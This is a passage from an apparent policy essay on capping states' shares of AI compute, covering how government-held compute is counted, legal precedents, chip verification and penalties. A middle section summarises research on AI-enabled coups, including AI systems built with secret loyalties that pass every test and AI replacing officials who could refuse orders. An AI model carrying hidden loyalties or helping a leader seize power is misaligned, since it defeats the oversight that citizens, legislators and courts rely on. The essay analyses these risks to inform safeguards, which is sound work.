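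Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains outside American control. She notes that even close allies have called for non-American compute. She recommends technical methods that keep customers' data private from the data centre's operator, along with better access to AI applications so that countries feel less need for their own frontier compute. Even if privacy technology stops a foreign provider from reading a ministry's files, the provider can still switch off the service.

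Direct deals could give partners more chips, but they raise a problem for the argument that democracies should stay ahead. Egan describes a plan announced in May 2025 for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Under the Framework, the country's ordinary buyers could have had the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. The Emirates is a monarchy, so the case for supplying it has to depend on its usefulness as a partner. Egan wants safeguards to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States. Without them, the deals could create a new authoritarian competitor.

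The case for a coalition lead also depends on the coalition's leading member using its power well. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a "democratic lead" is mostly an American lead, and its safety depends on American courts, elections and laws continuing to restrain the government. Allies could make the arrangement safer if they owned more of the coalition's compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want allies to build more, but those countries are starting from far behind. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than the one complex Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

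A one-sided limit can restrict compute that a foreign government owns or pays for, which a rule separating chip, cloud and model companies in the United States cannot. A ministry that wants American chips needs the same licence as a private company, although the limit weakens as a country learns to make its own chips. The government that sets the limit can still buy as much as it likes. The same difference appears in the Framework's exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, which a government-controlled company could use only if that government was the United States. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the Framework but kept that exception.

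## Whose compute counts when a government owns, funds or can take it over

Companies legally own about four-fifths of the computing performance of the world's large AI systems, and governments own only a small share. The government share looks much larger if it includes hardware that governments pay for, direct through companies they control, or could requisition in an emergency. A limit on companies may miss most of this hardware. An agreement that limits states can cover it, but only if it specifies which hardware counts towards which state.

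### Four ways a government can hold compute

**China's national network.** In June 2026 Chinese officials were drafting a plan to spend about two trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on linked data centres, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. The $295 billion excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and might change.

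Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, as a forecast of the total investment that a data infrastructure programme would bring about. That investment may not all be public money, so the state's share of the $295 billion is uncertain.

The sum, about $60 billion a year, is small next to American private spending. Trivium China puts the capital spending of the American hyperscalers at $760 billion in 2026. But the sum is large within China. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. If the $60 billion-a-year plan goes ahead and public money pays for more than half of it, the Chinese state will spend at least one and a half times as much a year as Alibaba.

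An H100-equivalent cost about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, spending half of the $295 billion on chips would buy about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's stock at the end of 2025. The number could be much lower, because Chinese factories may not be able to make that many advanced chips.

Part of China's national computing network already exists. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 exaflops (2,185 × 10^18 operations per second) in June 2026, up 177% in a year. That is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents if these are 16-bit operations, or half that if they are 8-bit. The figure covers the whole country, so it includes private chips. A national platform connects regional computing services, and more than 200 providers sell through it. When companies sell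 spare capacity on a state-run marketplace, the government learns what capacity exists and who has it, but the sale does not give it control of their chips.

Public funding can give a government more direct control. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* reports that the Chinese government told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Even a small subsidy could therefore let the government choose a data centre's hardware.

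**Gulf sovereign funds.** A government can also pay for compute in another country. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that the sovereign fund Mubadala co-founded in 2024, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of data centres in the United States. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund instead set up its own AI company, Humain, in 2025 to build data centres in Saudi Arabia.

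Government funding is a weaker sign of control than full ownership, so the two should be treated differently. A fund that owns a whole company can decide who uses its chips. A fund with a minority stake in an American data centre gets a return on its money and perhaps a seat on the board, but it usually cannot switch the machines to its own projects.

The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit operations. Together they make up 0.3% of the American total of 15 million H100-equivalents.

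The US government uses more compute than it owns. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud computing under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The statistics count the chips used for this work as the companies' property.

**Powers over private companies.** The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, has let presidents allocate materials, services and facilities and make companies fill defence orders before others. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further by allowing the state to requisition civilian property during a mobilisation.

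A government's power to take over private facilities has limits, at least where courts are independent. In 1952 President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered the government to return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Whether a government can take over a data centre therefore depends on what the law allows, as well as on whether it has troops nearby.

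An American cap on companies would miss each of these four cases for a different reason. China Mobile's data centres are outside American jurisdiction. MGX holds shares in a venture, so an ordinary ownership rule would count the chips towards the company that owns or operates them. El Capitan belongs to the American government, which would write the cap into law. A power to requisition adds nothing to anyone's holding until a government uses it, and the government would then be acting under a different law. Vertical separation would not cover these cases either, because none of them depends on one company working in several layers of the industry.

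### What American courts can do

Congress could write a cap that expressly covered federal agencies, but courts would be unlikely to read one into ordinary antitrust law. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo* (2004), a company that had made mail sacks for the US Postal Service accused it of trying to create a monopoly. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Postal Service.

The Court first found that Congress had allowed lawsuits against the Postal Service. It then asked whether the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, applied. The Act imposes liability on any "person", a word that covers companies and even American state governments, but the Court had held decades earlier that it does not cover the United States itself. Because the Postal Service was part of the federal government, it was not a separate person and could not violate the Act.

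The Court left open whether the Postal Service would have been a "person" if Congress had set it up as a government corporation. The Act's definition of "person" includes corporations, so the answer could matter for a publicly owned cloud company, which some antimonopoly writers favour. Congress could avoid the doubt by stating in the company's charter that the cap applies to it.

Even an explicit cap on federal agencies would be awkward to enforce. The Justice Department would have to take the Defense Department to court, and both answer to the president. Congress could more simply refuse to fund a data centre that would take the government over the limit, because agencies need its approval to spend money. This would not stop an agency from using hardware that a company had already built.

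Foreign governments have different protections. In 1978 an American trade union sued OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and its 13 members for fixing the price of oil. The trial court dismissed the case, holding that the countries had sovereign immunity, which protects a state from being sued in another state's courts. On appeal, *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting* (Judge Choy, 1981) upheld the dismissal on a different ground, the act of state doctrine, under which an American court declines to judge the legality of what a foreign government does on its own territory.

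Choy gave two main reasons for restraint in his opinion. An injunction would have dictated how foreign governments managed their own natural resources, which could have disrupted American diplomacy, and there was no international consensus that cartels and production agreements were wrong. Both reasons apply to compute. Ordering China to sell a fifth of its chips would be at least as provocative, and no country has accepted a rule about how many chips a state may own.

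The law has since become less favourable to foreign governments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* describes two unanimous Supreme Court decisions, both written by Justice Antonin Scalia, who had represented the OPEC countries in the appeal. In 1990 the Court held that the act of state doctrine only stops a court from declaring foreign governments' official acts invalid, and does not protect those governments from embarrassment. In 1992 it held that a state acts commercially, and can lose its immunity, when it behaves like a private participant in a market. For example, a contract to buy army boots is commercial because a private company can also buy boots.

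Renting out servers is commercial by the same test, so a Chinese state company that ran a data centre in Virginia and sold computing to American customers could not expect immunity from a suit about that business. A company organised under foreign law also counts as a "person" under the Sherman Act. A domestic cap could therefore apply to the Virginia data centre as it would to one of Google's.

The same company's data centres in Guizhou, in south-west China, would be much harder for an American court to reach. The immunity statute generally allows suits over commercial conduct abroad only if that conduct has a direct effect in the United States, and it is hard to see how owning chips in Guizhou would have one. Even if the company lost the case, it could leave its Chinese hardware running, because an American court has no officers there to seize it.

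The NOPEC bill would have allowed antitrust suits against foreign states over oil cartels. Congress could pass a law modelled on it for compute, but that law would cover agreements between states to limit output or fix prices, so it would not apply to a government that built a huge stock of chips on its own.

### Counting companies towards their state

A treaty avoids the problem of jurisdiction because the state itself accepts the limit. It still needs a rule for which compute counts as the state's, and a state's total can be several times larger under one rule than under another.

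Suppose a country has 15 of the world's 100 units of compute, split equally among five companies. Each company has 20% of the national total and 3% of the world total, so all five would comply with company caps of 25% of national compute and 10% of world compute. But if the companies' chips count towards the state's share, the state holds 15% of the world total and breaks a 10% limit on states. Splitting each company in two would not change the state's share.

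Suppose that five companies have 15 units of compute between them. Company A is state-owned. The government paid a third of the cost of company B's chips and has reserved half of company C's chips for the next five years. Companies D and E have no government money or contracts. In an emergency, the government could requisition everything. The full 15 units count towards the state only under a broad rule that includes any compute the government could requisition.

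| What counts towards the government | Units |
|---|---|
| Chips that its ministries own directly | 0 |
| Chips of companies that it controls (A) | 3 |
| Those chips and the part of B's that it paid for | 4 |
| Those chips and the half of C's that it has reserved | 5.5 |
| All chips that it could lawfully requisition | 15 |

Only the last rule puts the state over a 10% limit. Negotiators would have reason to argue for whichever rule gave their own country the smallest share. China might want to exclude private companies. That would also leave out most American compute, so the United States might agree. The two governments could then sign a limit that covered little of the hardware either could use in a war.

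EU merger control already has a test for counting state companies together. A deal needs the European Commission's approval only if the companies involved are large enough. EDF, a French electricity company, and CGN, a Chinese state-owned nuclear company, planned to build power stations together in Britain. They argued that the EU's merger rules did not apply because CGN's European sales were below the €250 million threshold. In *Case M.7850* (2016), the Commission rejected this argument and added the sales of other Chinese state energy companies to CGN's, which took the total over the threshold.

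The Commission tests whether a company decides its strategy, business plan and budget independently of the state, and whether the state can coordinate the commercial conduct of the companies it owns. CGN replied that Chinese law separates government from business management and that it shared no directors with SASAC, the agency that holds the central government's shares. CGN also had a policy against giving confidential information to other state companies.

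The Commission gave more weight to SASAC's powers. SASAC could appoint and remove state companies' senior managers and assessed their work every year, and the companies had to send it their annual investment plans. CGN and other nuclear companies had also formed an alliance, reportedly at the government's direction, to compete less with each other in export markets. The Commission concluded that central state companies in the energy industry did not make decisions independently of SASAC.

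This is a useful precedent for China's computing network. China Mobile and China Telecom are also centrally owned, and a government plan making them the main operators of a national network would be good evidence that the state can coordinate them. The test would not cover Alibaba or Tencent, because SASAC does not own them.

The decision was also narrower than the rule a share cap would need. It covered only the energy industry and left open whether to include companies owned by provincial governments. That question could matter a great deal for data centres that Chinese provinces help to build. The Commission used the combined sales to decide whether it had authority to review the deal, and then approved it.

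Treating state companies as one group can weaken competition law. Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* warns that agreements and mergers within such a group may fall outside the EU's rules, because they would count as internal to a single company. A limit on states doesn't have this problem, because China's total stays the same if China Mobile passes chips to China Telecom.

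**Sponsors and the seabed.** The Law of the Sea Convention comes closer to a share cap on states. It governs mining on the seabed beyond national waters, where a company can apply for a mining area only if a member state sponsors it. The International Seabed Authority normally has to approve a plan that meets its conditions, but it does not have to if the state that submitted or sponsored the plan already has too much of the seabed (Annex III, article 6, in International Seabed Authority 2025).

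Two limits cap how much seabed a state may hold for mining polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of metal-rich rock on the sea floor. Under the local limit, the state's existing areas and the new one together may not exceed 30% of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the proposed site (120,000 square kilometres). The seabed-wide limit takes effect when a state already holds 2% of the total area open to mining. Both limits count the areas of companies that the state sponsors as well as its own.

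When several states sponsor a consortium, the Convention divides the consortium's area among them in proportion to their participation. If three equal partners applied for 90,000 square kilometres, 30,000 would count towards each sponsor's limit. The Authority can approve a plan that exceeds the limits if it decides that the state would not monopolise seabed mining or shut others out. This makes the limits more flexible, but it also gives a state near the limit a reason to lobby the Authority for an exception.

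For compute, the state where a company has its headquarters could act as its sponsor. Google's data centres around the world would then count towards the United States' share, and Alibaba's towards China's, and nobody would need to prove that either government gave the company orders. The seabed rule is attractive mainly because it makes a state answerable for its companies' holdings whether or not it controls the companies.

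But companies can sometimes choose a convenient sponsor. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores the Pacific seabed through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. A cloud company could similarly try placing its chips in a subsidiary in a small country with plenty of room under its limit. An agreement on compute would therefore have to classify subsidiaries by their ultimate parent, as the American rule of November 2026 on remote access does.

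A compute agreement would also lack a full record of holdings, which the Authority and the FCC have because nobody can lawfully start without their permission. It would need a register of existing chips before it could apply limits to new ones.

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi worth two units, and an Emirati state fund paid half the cost. The United States has authority over the company, and the Emirates could send police into the building. If the agreement counts the data centre in full towards both states, their combined total will be two units too high. This does no harm under a ceiling, because each total shows what that state might be able to use. It is a problem if the agreement divides the world's compute into national shares that must add up to 100%. The seabed method would assign one unit to each state and keep the sum right, but it would understate what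 either could take in a crisis.

A funding threshold, such as the one-quarter share in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, can leave out a large amount of compute that a government financed. If a sovereign fund paid for 20% of each of five data centres, and each data centre had a million H100-equivalents, the fund would have financed a million H100-equivalents without reaching the threshold at any of them.

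**A separate limit on the government's own holding.** The broadest rule counts everything a government could requisition. Most governments can take private property in wartime, so this rule comes close to counting all the compute on a state's territory. If a country has 15 units, all 15 count against the government whether they belong to five independent companies or to the army, so it would lose nothing under the treaty by nationalising them.

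An agreement could solve this by setting one limit on all the compute attributed to a country and a lower limit on what its government owns, controls or has reserved. In the example, the limits might be 15 units and six. The government, with 5.5 units, would comply, but it would exceed the lower limit if it nationalised company D. The lower limit would be harder to check, because inspectors would need to read contracts and ownership records as well as count chips.

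### The home government as the largest holder

Even with a cap on companies, the US government would be far from owning the most compute in the country, though some people worry that a cap would make the home government the most powerful holder. A 25% domestic cap would leave Google with 3.75 million H100-equivalents, as much compute as 85 supercomputers the size of the government's El Capitan. A 10% cap would leave it with as much as 34. Classified computers would add to the federal total, but they would have to add a great deal to put the government ahead of Google.

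A cap that counts only company hardware could protect the government's position as the largest holder of computing power. Suppose five companies each hold 20% of a country's company-owned compute, the most the cap allows, and the government then builds a national laboratory with more compute than any one of them. No company could overtake the government unless the others grew too, because each would already be at its limit. Congress could prevent this by applying the same percentage to federal agencies, or by requiring a vote before the government's fleet grew larger than the largest private one.

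The worry is more realistic in China, where the state may soon be spending faster than the largest private companies and a cap on Alibaba and Tencent would widen its lead. But the Chinese government already has strong powers over both companies, so the cap would change who owns the compute more than who controls it.

This also applies to the United States, though less strongly. If compute that the government can lawfully commandeer counts as its own, the government may be the largest holder with or without a cap. A cap could still affect how easily the government can commandeer that compute, because it would divide the industry among more companies. The government can send one order under the Defense Production Act to five companies as easily as to one, but each company has its own lawyers, who can challenge the order, and its own engineers, who can refuse to help or tell the press.

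Having more companies can also weaken each one's power to refuse a government. A government with several good suppliers can drop one that objects to a surveillance project and hire another. A sole supplier would have more bargaining power, but it would also be a more tempting target for takeover, and its chief executive might be a threat. On balance, several suppliers seem safer than one, provided that a public authority sets the same minimum conditions for all of them, because otherwise the government can choose the company with the fewest scruples.

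### Whether a limit on the state restrains its leaders

A treaty limits how much compute a state holds compared with other states. A leader who wants to seize power at home needs an advantage over courts, legislators, voters and parts of the army. A treaty could therefore succeed in limiting the state's share and still do almost nothing to stop such a leader.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how advanced AI might help a small group take over a country, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The argument is about systems much more capable than those of 2025, which could outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

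AI systems could help people seize power in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that then pass every test and spread through the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack military equipment or design weapons.

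The first of these removes an old protection. Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If AI systems had been doing those commanders' jobs, the outcome would have depended on the systems' training.

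A treaty limit would probably leave more than enough compute for a coup that used AI systems in place of people. Suppose an agreement allowed the United States five million H100-equivalents, a third of what it had at the end of 2025, and one H100-equivalent could run an AI system that did the work of one person. The second assumption is rough, since nobody knows how much compute such a system would need. The country could then run five million of these systems, compared with its roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops. Even a tenth of the allotment would support 500,000 artificial soldiers, analysts and officials. Forethought notes that coups have sometimes succeeded with just a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

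Cutting the national total also leaves the domestic balance unchanged if everyone's holding shrinks by the same proportion. If a president controls 4 units of compute and companies hold 11, halving both leaves the president in much the same position, with 2 units against 5.5. The balance could get worse if the president gave most of the national quota to an ally.

A government may not need many chips of its own, either. According to Forethought, an executive order gives some US agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The Defense Department reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran. Even if all this work ran on private hardware, it gave the government capabilities that wouldn't show up in a count of the chips it owns.

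A limit on the state's total would still help people in other countries. Forethought warns that a successful coup in the country with the most advanced AI could give its leaders effective control over the rest of the world. A dictator with 25 of the world's 100 units would find such control much harder to gain than one with 75. Inspections under the treaty might also reveal that an army was running far more AI work than it had declared. But the inspectors would normally report to an international body, so the country's own legislators might never see the findings unless the treaty or a national law required it.

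### Several suppliers and a watchful legislature

Forethought's remedies deal mostly with how governments buy and use AI. It recommends that armed forces buy systems from several companies and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that governments avoid putting all advanced AI development into one central project unless this is needed to reduce other risks. Domestic caps support buying from several companies, because a government cannot do so if only one has enough compute to compete.

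Suppose an army buys its robots from three suppliers, and each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having hidden a secret loyalty in them. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10% with a single supplier to about 27% with three. Buying from several companies is therefore safer only if the uncompromised robots can detect or stop the compromised ones. If a third of the army's robots could carry out a coup before the rest reacted, three suppliers would be more dangerous than one.

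Having several suppliers offers less protection against a leader who openly demands obedience, because a president can write the same demand into every contract. The companies may not learn how the government uses their models, since contracts often forbid them to keep the data and much of the work is secret.

Legislators are better placed to deal with this. Forethought wants the US Congress to require agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Automated systems would report signs of misuse to a special court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security agencies would gain a clearer right to speak to Congress, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, would get more staff and powers to examine military AI. Congress has to pass bills on defence and intelligence every year, so reformers could regularly try to add these rules.

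AI could make such oversight easier because an AI system leaves records that another system can search, whereas a human official can carry out an improper order without writing anything down. Forethought also supports training AI systems in government to follow the law as well as instructions, although lawyers would have to decide which laws the systems should follow and what they should do when a case is unclear.

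A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might first dismantle these protections, and Forethought accepts that many of them could be removed. But it argues that a president cannot cancel every safeguard alone, and that leaders may be less likely to try when they see no clear opportunity. This argument is reasonable where the legislature is willing to oppose the president. It is much less reassuring where the president's party controls the legislature and its members fear the president, and it offers little reassurance in China, where the legislature does not act as an independent check.

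Legislators and judges will also need their own AI systems to examine what the executive is doing. A treaty that counts all of a state's compute as one holding cannot distinguish a president's chips from those used by a committee investigating that president. National law would have to make that division, for instance by giving Congress a separate computing budget and barring the executive from switching off its computers.

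## Whether a limit on states can be checked and enforced

A regulator can demand Google's records to find out how much compute the company holds, and a court can fine Google for lying or order it to sell some of its computing hardware. Larsen and Dean think thorough audits could measure, to within about 6%, how a company uses its compute, even if the company tried to mislead the auditors.

No court can force a state to obey a limit on computing power. A government can refuse to admit inspectors, keep a data centre secret or leave the agreement, and it has an army to guard its buildings. In 1993 North Korea refused to let nuclear inspectors into two sites where they suspected it was hiding waste from making plutonium. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had noticed the problem in good time, but the penalties other governments were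 willing to use did not stop North Korea.

### Counting chips and checking their use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI rules into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers produced their declared models as they say they did, and that the models pass the tests the agreement requires. They also have to account for all the work done in known data centres, and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

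To check a share cap, inspectors have to count the chips in known data centres and look for hidden ones, but they don't need to know what the chips are doing, as they would for a ceiling on training runs. They could therefore do their work without seeing models, code or customers' data, which are the secrets that companies and governments guard most closely. But a share cap also requires a record of who owns, controls or has reserved each chip, which a ceiling on training runs doesn't need.

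Experts can seem to disagree about whether verification methods are ready because some mean counting chips and others mean checking how the chips are used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the amount and location of compute among the things inspectors could check now or soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances. But the blogger David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again under supervision.

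| Method | What it can show | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | In use | Resale and smuggling |
| Satellite images and power data | Where the largest sites are | In use | Small or shared sites |
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a declared site has | Could begin at once | Needs the state's consent |
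| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Early use | Tampering and low accuracy |
| Network taps and sensors | What work the chips do | Small pilots | Needs much more research |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false records | Could begin soon | Loyal or frightened staff |

### From the factory to the data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and new training methods let developers train a model across many separate sites. The chips come from very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and each existing chip where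 they first found it, then make sure each one stayed under monitoring.

Old chips are harder to track, because a seller's records may end with the first buyer. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. TSMC's records also leave out chips made in Chinese factories, so inspectors would need the same access to those factories as to TSMC's.

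Satellite images provide a separate check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with company announcements for a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It finds inconsistencies and concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone.

Images and electricity data work best for finding very large sites. If an H100-equivalent uses 1.4 kilowatts, a hidden stock of 600,000, or 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, would need about 840 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A government would struggle to hide that much power use at one site. If it spread the chips among existing data centres, they would be much harder to tell apart from chips used for ordinary business.

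Checking a limit on states requires inspections inside data centres. Scher and Thiergart think these could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

Military sites are the hardest to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information. A government might let inspectors into a state telecoms company's data centre but not into a weapons laboratory.

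Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, though the host may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a public accusation is a serious diplomatic step. Routine visits to every large data centre would avoid this problem because no state would have to accuse another.

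Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. Under a share cap, inspectors could respond more mildly by estimating the number of chips from the site's electricity supply and counting them all towards the state's share. A site with a 100-megawatt connection would count as about 71,000 H100-equivalents until the government let inspectors in and they found fewer.

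### Devices on chips, and people who know

A chip can help prove its location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify this key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

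Early versions of tools for locating chips exist. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's tracking tool covers 100,000 chips, and the research centre CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which lies across a narrow strait. If an agreement assigned chips to the country where they were located, inspectors would have to settle such cases in person. The exact location would matter less if each chip counted towards its owner's home country.

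Other devices would check what chips do. Baker and colleagues describe taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use. Analysts would then compare the results with the work the data centre had declared. Amodo, an engineering company that builds such equipment, describes a pilot with taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200s in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

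Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires constantly exchanging very large files. Inspectors could enforce the limit without reading any code.

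Nobody knows when the more ambitious devices will be secure enough to use between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. Governments would be unwise to sign a treaty that depended on the devices while estimates are this far apart. Without them, a share cap could still start, but a ceiling on training runs would be much harder to check.

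People who work on a secret project may also report it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, and Baker and colleagues say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 500 people know about a hidden data centre, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the government frightens them enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 39%. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other state's permission, but third countries may find the agencies' evidence hard to check.

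### Finding 98.5% of the chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under its Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in giant data centres that are easy to find, and the two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate assumes that both governments open those records and let each other's auditors in. It also depends on there being few companies that design or make AI chips, all of them in the United States, China or places that one of the two can strongly influence.

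The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be 300,000. If the stock has since grown 2.5-fold, as sales have, it is now about 50 million and the missing part is 750,000. Astral Codex Ten also applies the percentage to China alone, which had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5% of its stock would have been 30,000.

Smuggling makes the estimate look optimistic. Epoch AI's central figure for smuggled chips in China is 660,000 H100-equivalents. To leave only 300,000 missing from the 2025 world stock, inspectors would have to find at least 360,000 of these, even if they found every other chip. To leave only 30,000 missing in China, they would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips. Customer records would be of limited help, because smuggling makes those records wrong. The Chinese government could find many of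 the chips if it wanted to, but a verification system has to work even when a government would rather keep them.

Finding 98.5% of the chips would be more than enough to enforce a cap on national shares, because the missing 30,000 H100-equivalents are 0.15% of the 2025 world total, too little to affect any state's compliance. But it would not prevent a secret breach of the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP. The missing chips could complete a run of that size in about nine hours at half their top speed.

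The AI Futures Project expects any hidden project to be too small to make fast progress. In its scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, or 1/400 of the world's total of about 200 million. The plan also relies on better technology, including improved lie detectors, to expose a hidden project later.

### Hidden stock changes everyone's share

To check an absolute ceiling on China's compute, inspectors need to count only the compute that belongs to China, but to check a cap on its share, they also need to know how much compute everyone else has.

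Suppose a treaty caps China at 15% of the world's AI computing power. China declares 15 of the 100 units declared worldwide but hides another three. The hidden units count toward both China's holding and the world total, so China's true share is 18 out of 103, or 17.5%. False declarations by other countries also affect the calculation of China's share, because they change the world total.

| What happens | China's share on paper | China's true share |
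|---|---|---|
| Every declaration is accurate | 15% | 15% |
| China hides 3 units | 15% | 17.5% |
| The United States hides 10 units | 15% | 13.6% |
| China hides 3 and the United States hides 10 | 15% | 15.9% |
| A friend of China declares 10 units that do not exist | 13.6% | 15% |

If the United States hid 10 units, the official figures would limit China to 15 units, although the agreement it had signed would allow it 16.8. China would therefore have good reason to want American data centres, including military ones, inspected as closely as its own.

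Inspectors would also have to check that declared chips exist. If a country friendly to China declared ten units that did not exist, the reported world total would rise and China could buy 1.8 more units without appearing to break the cap. An absolute ceiling would remove this incentive, because one country's false declaration would not raise another's limit.

Mistakenly counting countries' chips on different dates could do as much harm as cheating. If every country's stock grew 2.5 times a year and inspectors counted China's chips three months after everyone else's, they would find nearly 19 units and calculate a share of 18.2%. This apparent breach would be larger than the real one from hiding three units. The treaty would have to set one date for every count, and inspectors would have to adjust for chips that arrived before or after it.

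A share cap becomes harder to check as it spreads compute across more countries. Scher and Thiergart note that verification is easier when compute is concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments have to take part. If a treaty moved 50 of the American units to 50 other countries, inspectors would need agreements with all of them, and each would be another place to hide chips. Equal shares would therefore require a much larger inspectorate than the present distribution.

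### Penalties against a state

The most natural penalty for having too many chips is to stop supplying new ones. This could work quickly because the world's stock is growing so fast. Suppose inspectors find that China has 18 of the world's 103 units and suppliers cut it off, while everyone else's stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year. China's share would fall back to 15% in about two and a half months and to under 8% within a year, without anyone removing a chip. Even if Chinese factories increased the country's stock by half in that year, its share would fall to about 11%.

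Cutting off a violator's chip supply would achieve much less if the treaty had also frozen the world's total compute, because the violator's share would fall only as its chips wore out. A cut-off would also be hard to use against the United States, which has three-quarters of the world's compute. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle stop supplying it with advanced chips and chip-making machines, but both depend on the United States for their security.

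Broader sanctions have a similar limitation. The UN Security Council can order every country to impose them, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. Other governments could still act together to put strong pressure on a small country that hosted undeclared chips, but sanctions against the United States or China, the two largest economies, would be very expensive for the countries that imposed them.

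*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a former national security official wants the United States to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI, and to begin preparing drills. No treaty would authorise such an attack. It could start a war between two nuclear powers, and it could destroy only the data centres that had been located.

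### Mutually assured compute destruction

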